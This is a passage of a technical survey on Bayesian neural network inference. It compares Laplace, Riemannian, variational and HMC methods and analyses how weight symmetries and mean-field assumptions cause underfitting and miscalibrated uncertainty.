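Here h is the step size, ε is now a vector of standard normal noise, and G is the metric, recomputed from the GGN after each step. If G stayed fixed at its value at ŵ, the process would produce samples from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian. In a linear model the GGN is the same everywhere, so a single large step is enough. Roy and colleagues therefore regard linearised Laplace as the one-step version of their sampler, and as invariant for infinitesimally small moves.

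They describe one version of the diffusion that moves through equivalent weights and another that moves only in image directions. Their benchmarks use the second, which never explores the null space and so also misses functions that differ only away from the training data. In the two-weight example, even a straight step of one standard deviation along the image direction is harmless. It leads to (1.05, 1.05) and a prediction of 1.10, which is consistent with the noise. The benchmarks lack a useful control, a plain Gaussian restricted to the image and evaluated through the real network, so they cannot show how much of the improvement comes from following the curved geometry and how much from leaving out the null directions.

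### What the diffusion experiments found

Roy and colleagues used a network with 44,000 weights for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet with about 272,000 weights for CIFAR-10. They sampled 20 networks per prediction. The table gives their test accuracies.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Laplace | 0.146 | 0.098 | 0.717 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.926 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
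| Diffusion | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.905 |
| Trained network alone | 0.988 | 0.904 | 0.913 |

The diffusion clearly beats both Laplace methods, but not the trained network. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy is 0.905 in the main results and 0.889 in the appendix, where its NLL is 0.403, compared with 0.333 for the trained network. Its FashionMNIST NLL is 0.275 in the appendix and 0.001 in the main results. The second value is impossible at 90.6% accuracy, because the errors alone would contribute at least 0.065.

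The comparison with linearised Laplace favours the diffusion less than it appears to, because Roy and colleagues tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace and used the same value for all three methods. Immer and colleagues tuned it for each method, and their linearised predictions matched the trained network.

The results are similar on unfamiliar images. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.599 for sampled Laplace, 0.854 for linearised Laplace, 0.862 for the diffusion and 0.878 for the trained network. For distinguishing MNIST from FashionMNIST, the diffusion scored 0.909 and the trained network 0.907. This is a small benefit, given that recognising unfamiliar inputs is a main reason for using a Bayesian network.

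Roy and colleagues tested the role of the null space by computing the exact GGN of a small convolutional network on MNIST from training subsets of different sizes. A smaller subset gives a GGN of lower rank and hence a larger null space. The training accuracy of sampled Laplace fell as the null space grew, as their theory predicts. But using fewer examples also shrinks the nonzero eigenvalues, which widens the Gaussian in the image directions too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the null space.

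In the larger benchmarks, the exact null space may be small. MNIST has 60,000 training images with ten outputs each, so the GGN could have full rank in a network of 44,000 weights. It could also have full rank in the 272,000-weight ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The implementation computes about 2,000 leading eigenvectors for the smaller network and 5,000 for the ResNet, and sampled Laplace treats the remaining 95% and 98% of directions as flat. This is reasonable because a few eigenvalues dominate the GGN, but "null space" in these experiments means nearly flat directions.

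### What the argument requires

The diffusion needs accurate products with the full GGN, which take a lot of memory and computation. Storing 5,000 eigenvectors in single precision takes about 5 gigabytes for a network with 272,000 weights, and would take about 460 gigabytes for ResNet-50, a common image network with 23 million weights. The sampler also recomputes the eigenvectors at every step of every sample. In the DTU lecture, Hauberg calls Riemannian diffusion "too expensive to be worth it" and says the group does not currently recommend its own methods.

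The argument fails when the covariance is approximated to save computation. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights, each with derivative 1 at the only training input, and again a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior precision of 1. With the full GGN, the predictive variance at that input is 0.01. A diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101 and treats the weights as independent, so the predictive variance is 1000/101, or 9.9. The predictive standard deviation is then about 3 at an input where the noise standard deviation is only 0.1. Linearisation does not help, because the diagonal covariance lacks the small variance that the data require in the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

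Roy and colleagues observed that linearisation helped diagonal and last-layer approximations less than the full one. But KFAC does not preserve the null space exactly either, and linearisation still raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 21.7% to 81.4% in Immer and colleagues' experiments, so cancellation in the null space cannot be the only reason linearisation works. Linearisation also makes the output change in proportion to the weight displacement, however large, whereas a deep network can produce almost any output far from its trained weights.

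The usual Laplace metric is GGN + αI, where αI comes from the prior. For any α above zero, αI gives a positive length to steps between equivalent weights, so the resulting diffusion is not invariant to reparameterisation. If α is zero, the matrix has no inverse, so the Gaussian is undefined. Restricting the diffusion to the image of the GGN avoids this problem but ignores the null space.

### Separate priors for normalised layers

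The prior can also be adjusted to cancel a symmetry, such as the one created by normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by any k > 0 does not change the function. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that the regularised loss of such a network has no minimum, because shrinking k always reduces the weight penalty. The value of k at which training stops depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and the error bars of linearised Laplace depend on that value.

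Suppose the output has derivative 1 with respect to a single normalised weight, and there is one observation with noise variance 1 and a prior precision of 1. The predictive variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Making the weight ten times larger leaves the function unchanged but reduces the derivative to 0.1, so the predictive variance falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.0099, which is about fifty times smaller.

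Antorán and colleagues give each normalised group of weights its own prior precision and choose the values that maximise an estimate of p(D). At k = 10 the best precision is a hundredth of its value at k = 1, which restores the variance to 0.5. They prove that the predictions then do not depend on k. A single shared precision cannot remove this dependence, because it also applies to the weights that are not normalised.

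They also recommend refitting the weights of the linearised model before choosing the precision, since the trained weights are not at a minimum. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, refitting lowered the NLL from 0.570 to 0.190, and adding separate precisions left it at 0.194. Restoring the invariance with separate precisions therefore contributed little of the gain in the classifiers, but it improved the NLL from −1.79 to −2.24 for a network that reconstructs images from noisy measurements.

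### Following the loss surface

Bergamin and colleagues keep the Laplace Gaussian but move its samples towards weights that fit the data. They treat the loss as a surface over weight space and draw a displacement v from the Gaussian. They then follow a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the surface, for one unit of time with starting velocity v, instead of adding v to the weights. A small step dw has squared length ‖dw‖² + (dL)², so climbing adds length. The corresponding metric is I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss.

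In the two-weight example, a straight step of one standard deviation along the null direction raises the data part of the loss by 12.5. The geodesic with the same starting velocity has a length of 1, so the loss cannot rise by more than 1 along it. This keeps the prediction within about 0.15 of the correct answer. The guarantee weakens in large networks, where a typical starting velocity is very long. Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that the method performs worse when the Hessian is extremely degenerate.

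A small convolutional network trained on 5,000 MNIST images reached 95.0% accuracy. Sampled Laplace reduced this to 88.7%, linearised Laplace left it almost unchanged at 94.9%, and the geodesic method raised it to 96.7%. The geodesic method also lowered the NLL from 0.167 to 0.115. Unlike the diffusion of Roy and colleagues, it clearly improved on the trained network, although with little training data. Its metric contains the identity matrix and so is not invariant under rescaling, which shows that exact invariance is not necessary for a much better fit.

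Every sample requires solving a differential equation. Each solver step needs the gradient of the loss and a product with its Hessian over the training data, and larger networks need more steps. Using 1,000 random images for each path reduced the computation but gave an accuracy of 95.7% and an NLL of 0.170, so the improvement in NLL was lost.

Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced this metric with the Fisher information. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, call that choice less efficient and return to the loss-surface metric. They apply it to generative models that have memorised training examples. Perturbing the weights with either the ordinary or the geodesic Laplace approximation reduced the copying, but the ordinary version damaged the fit more.

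Such methods are flexible enough in principle. Da Costa, Mucsányi and Hennig (2025) prove in *Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions* that a Gaussian passed through a suitable change of coordinates, or through geodesics under a suitable metric, can reproduce any distribution with a smooth density that is nowhere zero. But the proof builds the change of coordinates from the target's conditional distributions. For a posterior, these require integrals as hard as the original problem, so the proof gives no practical way to find the right metric.

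### Keeping only the null space

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, take the opposite course to the diffusion benchmarks. They remove all variance in the image and keep the prior's variance in the null space:

covariance = (1/α) × projection onto the null space

Under the linearised network, every sample then gives the same training predictions as the trained network, and their predictions differ only on other inputs. The earlier network with a bias, w₁ ReLU(w₂x) + w₃, is an example. At the weights (1, 1, 0), with one training input at 1/3 and α = 1, the standard deviation of the linearised prediction is 0 at the training input, 0.85 at x = 1 and 0.43 at x = −1.

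Computing the projection directly would require inverting a matrix with one row for each training output, or 500,000 rows for CIFAR-10. A direction lies in the null space of the whole data set only if it lies in the null space of every batch, so Miani and colleagues project a random vector onto each batch's null space in turn and repeat the cycle, a method due to John von Neumann. For a batch of 32 images with ten classes, the matrix to invert has 320 rows. Each cycle takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

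The method barely changes predictions on data like the training set. On CIFAR-10, both the projected posterior and the trained network had an accuracy of 0.894 and an NLL of 0.422. It improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs, though by varying amounts. The AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.861 for a network trained on FashionMNIST and shown MNIST digits, but only from 0.874 to 0.881 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers.

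Miani and colleagues also proved that linearised Laplace has positive variance on the training data, which they count as underfitting. With noisy data, however, exact Bayesian linear regression also has positive variance there. In the two-weight example, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the training input, and the projection reduces it to zero. Removing this variance is reasonable only when the noise is negligible, and they leave the high-noise case open.

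Networks with many outputs need a version that takes less computation. It replaces the rows for all outputs of an example with one row, the gradient of the example's loss. Samples preserve the loss on each training example to first order, but not the individual outputs. On a vision transformer with 28 million weights trained on ImageNet, a version of this kind lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.6% and raised the NLL from 1.358 to 1.427, while the AUROC against photographs of places rose from 0.751 to 0.756. On MNIST, the NLL rose from 0.080 to 1.225.

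Miani and colleagues report that the version that needs less computation improves calibration on MNIST, with an ECE of 0.666 against 0.787 for the trained network. These numbers cannot be the usual ECE. The trained network had an average confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.977, so its usual ECE is at most 0.042. The version that needs less computation had a confidence of 0.813 and an accuracy of 0.949, so its usual ECE is at least 0.136, which means its calibration is worse by that measure.

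### Leaving the flat directions out

David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, argues that much of the variance in the weights can lie along flat symmetry directions, where it adds little variety to the predictions. The method therefore spreads its samples over a few directions that affect the fit to the data, and evaluates the real network at those samples. It also builds a path through nearby low-loss weights and samples around points along it, so that the samples can follow a curved valley of low loss.

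On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.013, compared with 0.096 for the trained network and 0.028 for temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by one constant fitted on validation data. Around fully trained networks, most of the gain came from the samples centred on the trained weights, and the path added little. In a control with the same prior, random directions gave a slightly lower NLL but a worse ECE than the directions chosen by curvature, so much of the benefit may come from a small, well-tuned amount of noise in the weights. Temperature scaling had a lower NLL and ECE than David's method on ImageNet, and deep ensembles had the best accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-100.

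## How redundant weights distort variational inference

Unlike the Laplace approximation, variational inference chooses its Gaussian partly by how well networks sampled from it fit the training data. Mean-field inference still often underfits, because its objective also penalises moving away from the prior, and that penalty grows with the number of weights even when the extra weights add nothing that the data could determine.

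### The variational objective

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and averaging over weights drawn from q gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = log p(D) − { E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) }

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, maximising the expression in braces gives the q closest to the posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so this expression never exceeds log p(D), the log evidence. The expression is therefore usually called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

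In mean-field inference with an isotropic Gaussian prior, the KL term is a sum over weights. A weight with mean μ and variance s² contributes

½ [ μ²/τ² + s²/τ² − 1 − log(s²/τ²) ]

which is zero only if μ = 0 and s² = τ², the prior's own values. A weight with no effect on the training outputs gains nothing by leaving the prior, so it stays there. That is correct for one irrelevant weight, because the exact posterior leaves it at the prior too. The trouble starts when the data determine a combination of many weights but hardly constrain any of them individually.

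### A sum of many weights

Let the output be the sum of P weights, each with prior variance 1/P, so that the sum has prior variance 1. We observe the output 100 times with noise variance 1. The exact posterior variance of the sum is 1/101, or 0.0099, for every P.

A mean-field Gaussian with variance s² for each weight gives the sum a variance of Ps². Maximising the ELBO gives s² = 1/(P + 100), so the predictive variance is P/(P + 100). The table compares this variance with the KL penalty for a mean-field Gaussian that has the correct predictive variance of 1/101.

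| Number of weights P | Exact predictive variance | Mean-field predictive variance | Penalty for the correct variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 181 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 18,125 |

Reducing the predictive variance from 1 to 1/101 raises the average log likelihood by 49.5, whatever the number of weights P. With 100 weights, the penalty for this reduction is 181, which exceeds the gain, so the optimal variance is 0.5, between these two values. With 10,000 weights, the optimum is almost the prior.

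The exact posterior has a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the prior, because it narrows one direction in weight space, the sum of the weights, and leaves the others at the prior. At P = 100, any two weights have a correlation of just −0.01, but together the 4,950 pairs cancel 99% of the variance the sum would have if the weights were independent. A mean-field Gaussian has no correlations, so it must narrow every weight separately. The diagonal Laplace approximation fails in the same way, and gives identical variances when the posterior is Gaussian.

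### The invariance gap

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, analyse this model with a different scaling of the weights. Adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting 0.1 from another leaves the likelihood unchanged, a property they call translation invariance. They start from a mean-field approximation and build a second approximation by averaging its likelihood factor over all such shifts. Both fit the training data equally well on average, but their ELBOs differ by the KL divergence between the two approximations, which they call the invariance gap.

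In the example, a mean-field Gaussian with variance 1/(101P) for each weight gives the sum of the weights exactly the right variance. Its ELBO is 1.81 × (P − 1) lower than the exact posterior's, or about 179 lower at P = 100. The gap disappears when the mean-field Gaussian equals the prior, because shifting the weights then makes no difference. Maximising the mean-field ELBO therefore favours solutions close to the prior, even though the mean-field family contains one that predicts the sum correctly.

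Kurle and colleagues also put an upper limit on the KL term. The optimum must score at least as well as the prior, so its KL term cannot exceed the largest possible gain in fit, which is 100 for 100 observations all equal to 1. At P = 100, the Gaussian with the correct predictive variance has a KL term of more than 181, so it cannot be the optimum.

Their results are exact calculations for the linear model, with 10 or 100 identical observations and up to 1,000 weights, and they did not train any networks. The gap at the correct variance grew in proportion to the number of weights, while the variance that maximised the mean-field ELBO approached the prior's.

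They conclude that the mean-field Gaussian with the corrected variance is sufficient for prediction, but this holds only for inputs like those in the training data. Suppose a new input reverses the sign of half the weights in the sum. The data do not constrain this combination, so its exact posterior variance is still 1, but the corrected Gaussian gives it a variance of 1/101. The average over shifts is needed to restore the missing uncertainty.

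The argument also applies to networks because a unit's output on one training example does not change when its incoming weights move at right angles to the activations of the layer below. Each further example restricts these movements, just as it shrinks the null space. Kurle and colleagues have no efficient way to compute the gap for layered networks, and their equivalence holds only for transformations that preserve volume, which excludes the rescaling of ReLU units.

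### Permuted copies of the same network

Permutation symmetry produces a similar gap. Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues (2021), in *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets*, compare a single Gaussian with an equal mixture of all its permuted copies. The mixture's ELBO is higher by between zero and the logarithm of the number of copies. The gap is zero when the copies coincide, for example when every weight has mean zero and the same variance. It is largest when the copies are far apart, but there it is constant and does not affect the optimum, so permutations distort the approximation only where copies overlap.

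One experiment used 128 noisy points from a sinc curve (a decaying wave) and a network with five hidden layers of 32 units. Mean-field inference underfitted severely. Adding fixed random connections that bypass each layer, so that permuting the units changes the function, let the network fit the data well, although its uncertainty away from the data was still poor. This doesn't prove that symmetry caused the underfitting, because the fixed connections also pass the input through the network when the learned weights are near zero, which makes a collapse to the prior less harmful.

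Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, proved that in a network with one hidden layer, every weight setting has a permuted copy whose relative distance from it shrinks to zero as the width grows. They also fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two standard Gaussians, starting the search at one of the two centres. The fitted Gaussian ended up halfway between the centres until they were about five standard deviations apart, and settled on one of them beyond that distance.

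For weights, the point halfway between two copies can be a bad network. Gelberg and colleagues illustrate this with

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

trained on data from α|x|. The best settings are (α, −α) and (−α, α), which compute the same function, and halfway between them lies (0, 0), which computes zero everywhere.

Their remedy is a symmetrised posterior, the average of q over all permutations. Averaging over equivalent weights leaves the predictions unchanged but adds a term to the training objective that removes the penalty for choosing one of the equivalent copies. They estimate this term from a few random permutations at each training step.

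The measured gains are small. In the two-weight network with α = 0.2, the mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but the standard deviations across runs were 0.19 and 0.16. On MNIST, the accuracy of a network with 30 hidden units rose from 95.43% to 95.55%, and the gain was smaller in narrower networks. One reason may be that an estimator with 20 terms can add at most log 20 ≈ 3 to the ELBO, whereas the full correction for 30 units can be as large as log 30! ≈ 75. Random permutations will also rarely produce the nearby copies that matter. Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby permutations more often, and say that the growing variance of their estimator currently limits the method in larger models.

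Kobialka and colleagues list other proposed remedies, including sorting the biases of the hidden units, giving each parameter its own fixed offset, and using regularisation to remove the rescaling symmetry.

### Unused units

The earliest detailed evidence of this pull towards the prior came from small networks. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a mean-field network with 50 tanh units on the Boston Housing data, which have 506 examples and 13 input features. In 39 of the 50 units, the posterior over the output weight was concentrated near zero and the posterior over the incoming weights equalled the prior. The ELBO improved throughout training, but the log predictive density on the training data first rose and then fell, a sign of underfitting.

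Disconnecting a unit can improve the variational objective by reducing the KL term. With an N(0, 1) prior, narrowing one output weight around zero to a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes about 4.1 to this term. All 13 incoming weights can then return to the prior, where they contribute nothing, whereas keeping each of them at a standard deviation of 0.1 would contribute at least 23.5 in total.

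Poor optimisation could also have caused units to drop out, so Trippe and Turner generated data from a network drawn from the prior and started the search at the true weights. Units still dropped out, and more did so with fewer data. This is wrong from a Bayesian point of view, because with few data the output weights should remain uncertain.

Trippe and Turner also compared three nested families of Gaussians: one with a fixed variance for the weights, the mean-field family, and one with full correlations within each layer. The larger families can always reach an ELBO at least as high as the smaller ones, but they often predicted worse. On a yacht data set, the log predictive densities were −0.70, −1.00 and −2.26, from the smallest family to the largest. The fixed variance prevents a unit from dropping out in this way. The largest family's poor result is harder to interpret, because they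 could not use the same noise-reducing training technique for it.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that the predictions of the best mean-field approximation can converge to those of the prior as the network's width grows. The result holds for any fixed data set with Gaussian noise, provided the network is fully connected, its activation function is odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z), as for tanh), and its weights are scaled so that the prior on functions tends to a fixed Gaussian process. Hron and colleagues showed that the exact posterior instead converges to the Gaussian process posterior, so the failure comes from the mean-field approximation rather than the prior.

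The proof for one hidden layer of width m has three steps:

- The best q must score at least as well as the prior, which limits its KL penalty to a constant that does not depend on m.
- Under the prior, an odd unit has an average output of zero. Moving the network's mean prediction away from zero therefore requires shifting the means of both the incoming and the outgoing weights, and the KL penalty limits both shifts. The mean prediction is at most a constant times KL/√m.
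- The variance also approaches the prior's, so there is less and less improvement in fit to pay for any KL penalty, and the penalty itself tends to zero.

The bound is loose at ordinary widths. For a KL of 100 and an input of typical size, it limits the mean prediction to 4.2 at width 512, which doesn't rule out fitting targets of size 1, and to 0.09 at width one million. Measured convergence to the prior was much faster. With two training points at −1 and +1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's above a width of roughly 1,000.

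The theorem does not cover ReLU. A ReLU unit has a positive average output under the prior, so shifting each output weight by 1/√m gives the network a nonzero mean while adding only ½ to the total KL divergence. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a data set on which wide ReLU networks do not revert to the prior. On their other data sets, ReLU networks also fitted worse as they became wider, but it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior.

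Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, study linear networks with one hidden layer. They prove that at the best mean-field solution, at most one hidden unit has nonzero mean weights, and above a certain width none does. That width is 10,000 for one standardised input, a true slope of about 1, noise variance 1 and 100 observations.

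They then temper the likelihood, which multiplies the KL term by λ, and let λ shrink with the width m as k/mᶜ. The mean prediction starts to recover at c = ½, but the variance starts to recover only at c = 1. By then the mean has moved to the least-squares prediction and the prior no longer affects it, so no schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior. When data are plentiful, the error in the mean at c = 1 is small because the exact mean is close to the least-squares prediction.

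Zhang and Randrianarisoa also describe a 2026 proposal by Harvey and others to multiply the log likelihood by the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. For the sum of P weights, this would keep the mean-field variance at 0.5 for every P. The variance would no longer return to its prior value as P grows, but it would still be about 50 times too large.

Wide networks do not always collapse. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained mean-field versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the normal width, with an activation function that is not odd. At the largest width, the averaged predictions were nearly as accurate as those of the single network at the posterior mean. Weight noise hurt the averaged predictions when Ryum and Kang interpolated between two separately trained posteriors without first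 matching up their hidden units. Halfway between the posteriors, each layer's mean weights produced only about a quarter of the usual output energy for a given input, while the sampling noise stayed the same. The network at the interpolated mean still worked fairly well, but averaging predictions over the noisy weights lost most of that accuracy. At the largest width, halving the standard deviations there largely closed the gap between the two.

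### Too little variance in the weights, too much in the predictions

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that in linear regression, mean-field inference underestimates the uncertainty of the weights but overestimates the uncertainty of predictions where the training data lie. Textbooks usually warn of underestimation. The model in the paper has the correct prior and likelihood, so neither can be the cause of the overestimate.

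The exact posterior of this model is a Gaussian with a variance δ_q along each of its P principal directions. Let o_pq be the squared overlap between weight p and direction q, so that the overlaps for each weight add up to 1. The mean-field variance d_p of weight p then satisfies

1/d_p = Σ_q o_pq / δ_q

The mean-field variance of a weight is a weighted harmonic mean of the δ_q. The exact variance is their weighted arithmetic mean, which is never smaller. But a harmonic mean is never below its smallest term, so the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact variance in the direction that the data determine most precisely. With an isotropic prior, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

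For the sum of 100 weights, the exact variance is 1/10,100 in the direction of the sum and 0.01 in each of the other 99 directions. The mean-field variance of a weight is the harmonic mean of these variances, weighted by the weight's overlap with each direction. The overlaps average 0.01, so the mean-field variance is 0.005, much closer to 0.01 than to 1/10,100. This is 50.5 times too large along the sum and half the correct value in each other direction. The average of these 100 ratios is exactly 1, and Odgers and colleagues prove that this always holds. When a model has many poorly determined directions and few well-determined ones, the mean-field approximation must therefore overestimate the variance in those few by enough to offset all the underestimates.

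Their main theorem concerns the average predictive variance over the training inputs. With N observations, noise variance σ² and prior precision α,

mean-field average − exact average = (σ²α/N) × (sum of exact weight variances − sum of mean-field weight variances)

The right side is never negative, so mean-field inference is on average underconfident, or at best correct, on inputs distributed like the training data. The proof uses the identity that, under either posterior, the average predictive variance equals (σ²/N)(P − αS), where S is the sum of the weight variances. A smaller S therefore means a larger average predictive variance. In the example, going from the exact posterior to the mean-field one lowers S from 0.99 to 0.50 and raises the predictive variance by the same amount, from 0.0099 to 0.50.

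Odgers and colleagues found that, when all inputs lay along one diagonal line, the mean-field prediction was close to the exact one for 2 weights but almost indistinguishable from the prior for 1,024. With 1,024 weights, mean-field inference predicted much worse than the MAP estimate, which has no epistemic uncertainty. When they fitted a sinc curve with fixed bell-shaped functions, 16 functions gave about the right uncertainty and 1,024 gave far too much, although the exact posterior hardly changed.

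They also trained two small neural networks on a sine wave with IVON, one of the mean-field methods Cheng and colleagues compared. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars than the one with 16, although both means fitted reasonably well. They had no exact posterior to compare these networks with, and they call the evidence preliminary.

### How cooling compensates

In the linear model the mean-field mean is exact, and cooling only multiplies each variance by T. For the sum of 100 weights, T ≈ 0.02 reduces the predictive variance from 0.5 to the correct 0.0099. The mean-field approximation alone can therefore cause a cold posterior effect. This is consistent with the strong effect Cheng and colleagues found in mean-field methods.

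Tempering can also correct the variance, but it shifts the mean, and the shift is large when data are scarce. Suppose we observe the sum of 100 weights once and get 1. The exact posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Cooling the mean-field approximation to T = 0.505 reproduces both. Tempering reaches the same variance at λ = 0.01, but this raises the mean to 0.99.

One temperature cannot correct every prediction. For the input that reverses the signs of half the weights, after 100 observations, the exact variance is 1 and the mean-field variance is 0.5, so a temperature of 2 would be right. Cooling to 0.02 gives a variance of 0.0099, about a hundred times too small. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on standard regression data sets, using 500 basis functions and 15 random splits of each data set. They looked for the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest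 to the exact ones. It was below 1 for the training inputs and for similar test inputs, under every measure of distance they tried. For test inputs from outside the training range, it was always higher and often above 1. A user who tunes the temperature on ordinary validation data may therefore underestimate the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

### Independence depends on the coordinates

These failures come from assuming that individual weights are independent. In the example, we could rotate the coordinates so that one is the suitably scaled sum of the weights and the other P − 1 are at right angles to it. The isotropic Gaussian prior is the same in every rotated coordinate system, so the model does not change. But the exact posterior now has independent coordinates, so mean-field inference gives the correct variance of 1/101 for any P. In a real network, the right rotation depends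 on the data, takes a lot of computation to find, and varies across weight space.

It takes less computation to assume independence in other coordinates that the modeller fixes in advance. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product ABᵀ of two narrow matrices and places independent distributions on the entries of A and B. Weights that share entries of A or B are then correlated, and a layer with a 512 × 512 weight matrix and rank 10 needs about 20,000 variational parameters instead of 524,288. A and B have their own rescaling symmetry, because multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves ABᵀ unchanged.

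Changing the prior is a poor substitute for choosing better coordinates. With 100 weights and 100 observations that average 1, reducing the prior variance of the weights' sum from 1 to 0.01 would bring its mean-field variance to the correct value of 0.0099, but it would also shrink the mean prediction from 0.99 to 0.5. A prior variance chosen by validation will be a compromise between overestimating the variance and underestimating the mean.

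## What long-run sampling of the posterior shows

For the sum of many weights, an exact formula shows that the mean-field approximation is at fault. Real networks have no such formula, but a Markov chain that runs long enough draws samples from the exact posterior, which depends only on the prior and the likelihood. If near-exact samples under the usual Gaussian weight prior predict well, the poor predictions of faster methods come mostly from their approximations. If the samples predict badly, either the model is wrong or the chain has not run long enough, and telling which requires further evidence.

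### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a real image network

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran this test on networks that people use in practice. Their sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), treats the weights as a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It pushes the particle in a random direction, follows its frictionless motion in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. The steps introduce numerical error, so HMC compares the particle's total energy at the start and end and rejects some proposals. Stochastic-gradient samplers, such as the one Wenzel and colleagues used, usually skip this check and compute gradients from small batches, so their samples are biased.

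The main experiment used ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without data augmentation and with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step took a full pass over the images, so one sample needed as much computation as training 140 ordinary networks for 500 passes each. The experiment ran three chains of 290 samples, discarding the first 50 of each, and took more than 60 million passes on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Larger steps would have been faster, but in a shorter run without the final check, steps 50 times as long lowered the log predictive density from −0.331 to −0.895.

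The table compares HMC with faster methods. Agreement is the share of images that a method labels the same way as HMC. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two combined. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
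| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler, basic | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |

On ordinary test images, HMC beat the deep ensemble and was six points more accurate than a single network. Mean-field inference used the same prior variance but was three points less accurate than HMC, so the approximation caused the gap. The deep ensemble agreed with HMC's predictions more often than mean-field inference did. HMC also had the best accuracy and log predictive density on CIFAR-100 and on the film reviews. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the deep ensemble and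 0.991 for a method designed for that task.

The experiment excluded data augmentation because it has no clean Bayesian interpretation. This favours HMC in the comparison, since augmentation helps ordinary training a great deal. The ordinary network of Wenzel and colleagues, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, was about 92% accurate. The HMC result therefore shows that the exact posterior of this model is good for the data it was given, but not that a user would do better with it than with ordinary training.

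### Temperature and prior scale

The HMC samples came from the posterior at temperature 1, so good predictions with the Gaussian prior did not require a cold posterior. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log predictive density. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, about four points more than the original paper had reported. The sampler's settings may have caused that part of the cold posterior effect.

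They did reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10 with that code, and then switched its components on and off. The table's filter response normalisation replaces batch normalisation and normalises each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
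| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling helped only with data augmentation, whichever normalisation they used. They call the cold posterior effect largely an artefact of augmentation, and suggest that a lower temperature may be reasonable in that case because the altered copies act like extra data. Their conclusion fits the full data sets, but does not cover the small subsets of house-number images on which Noci and colleagues found the effect without augmentation.

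The scale of the prior mattered little. Very small variances hurt performance, but a wide range of larger ones gave similar results, and every variance tested beat ordinary training. These runs used single chains of 40 samples, so they show only relative performance. Replacing the Gaussian with a logistic prior or a mixture of two Gaussians changed accuracy on film reviews by at most 0.3 points.

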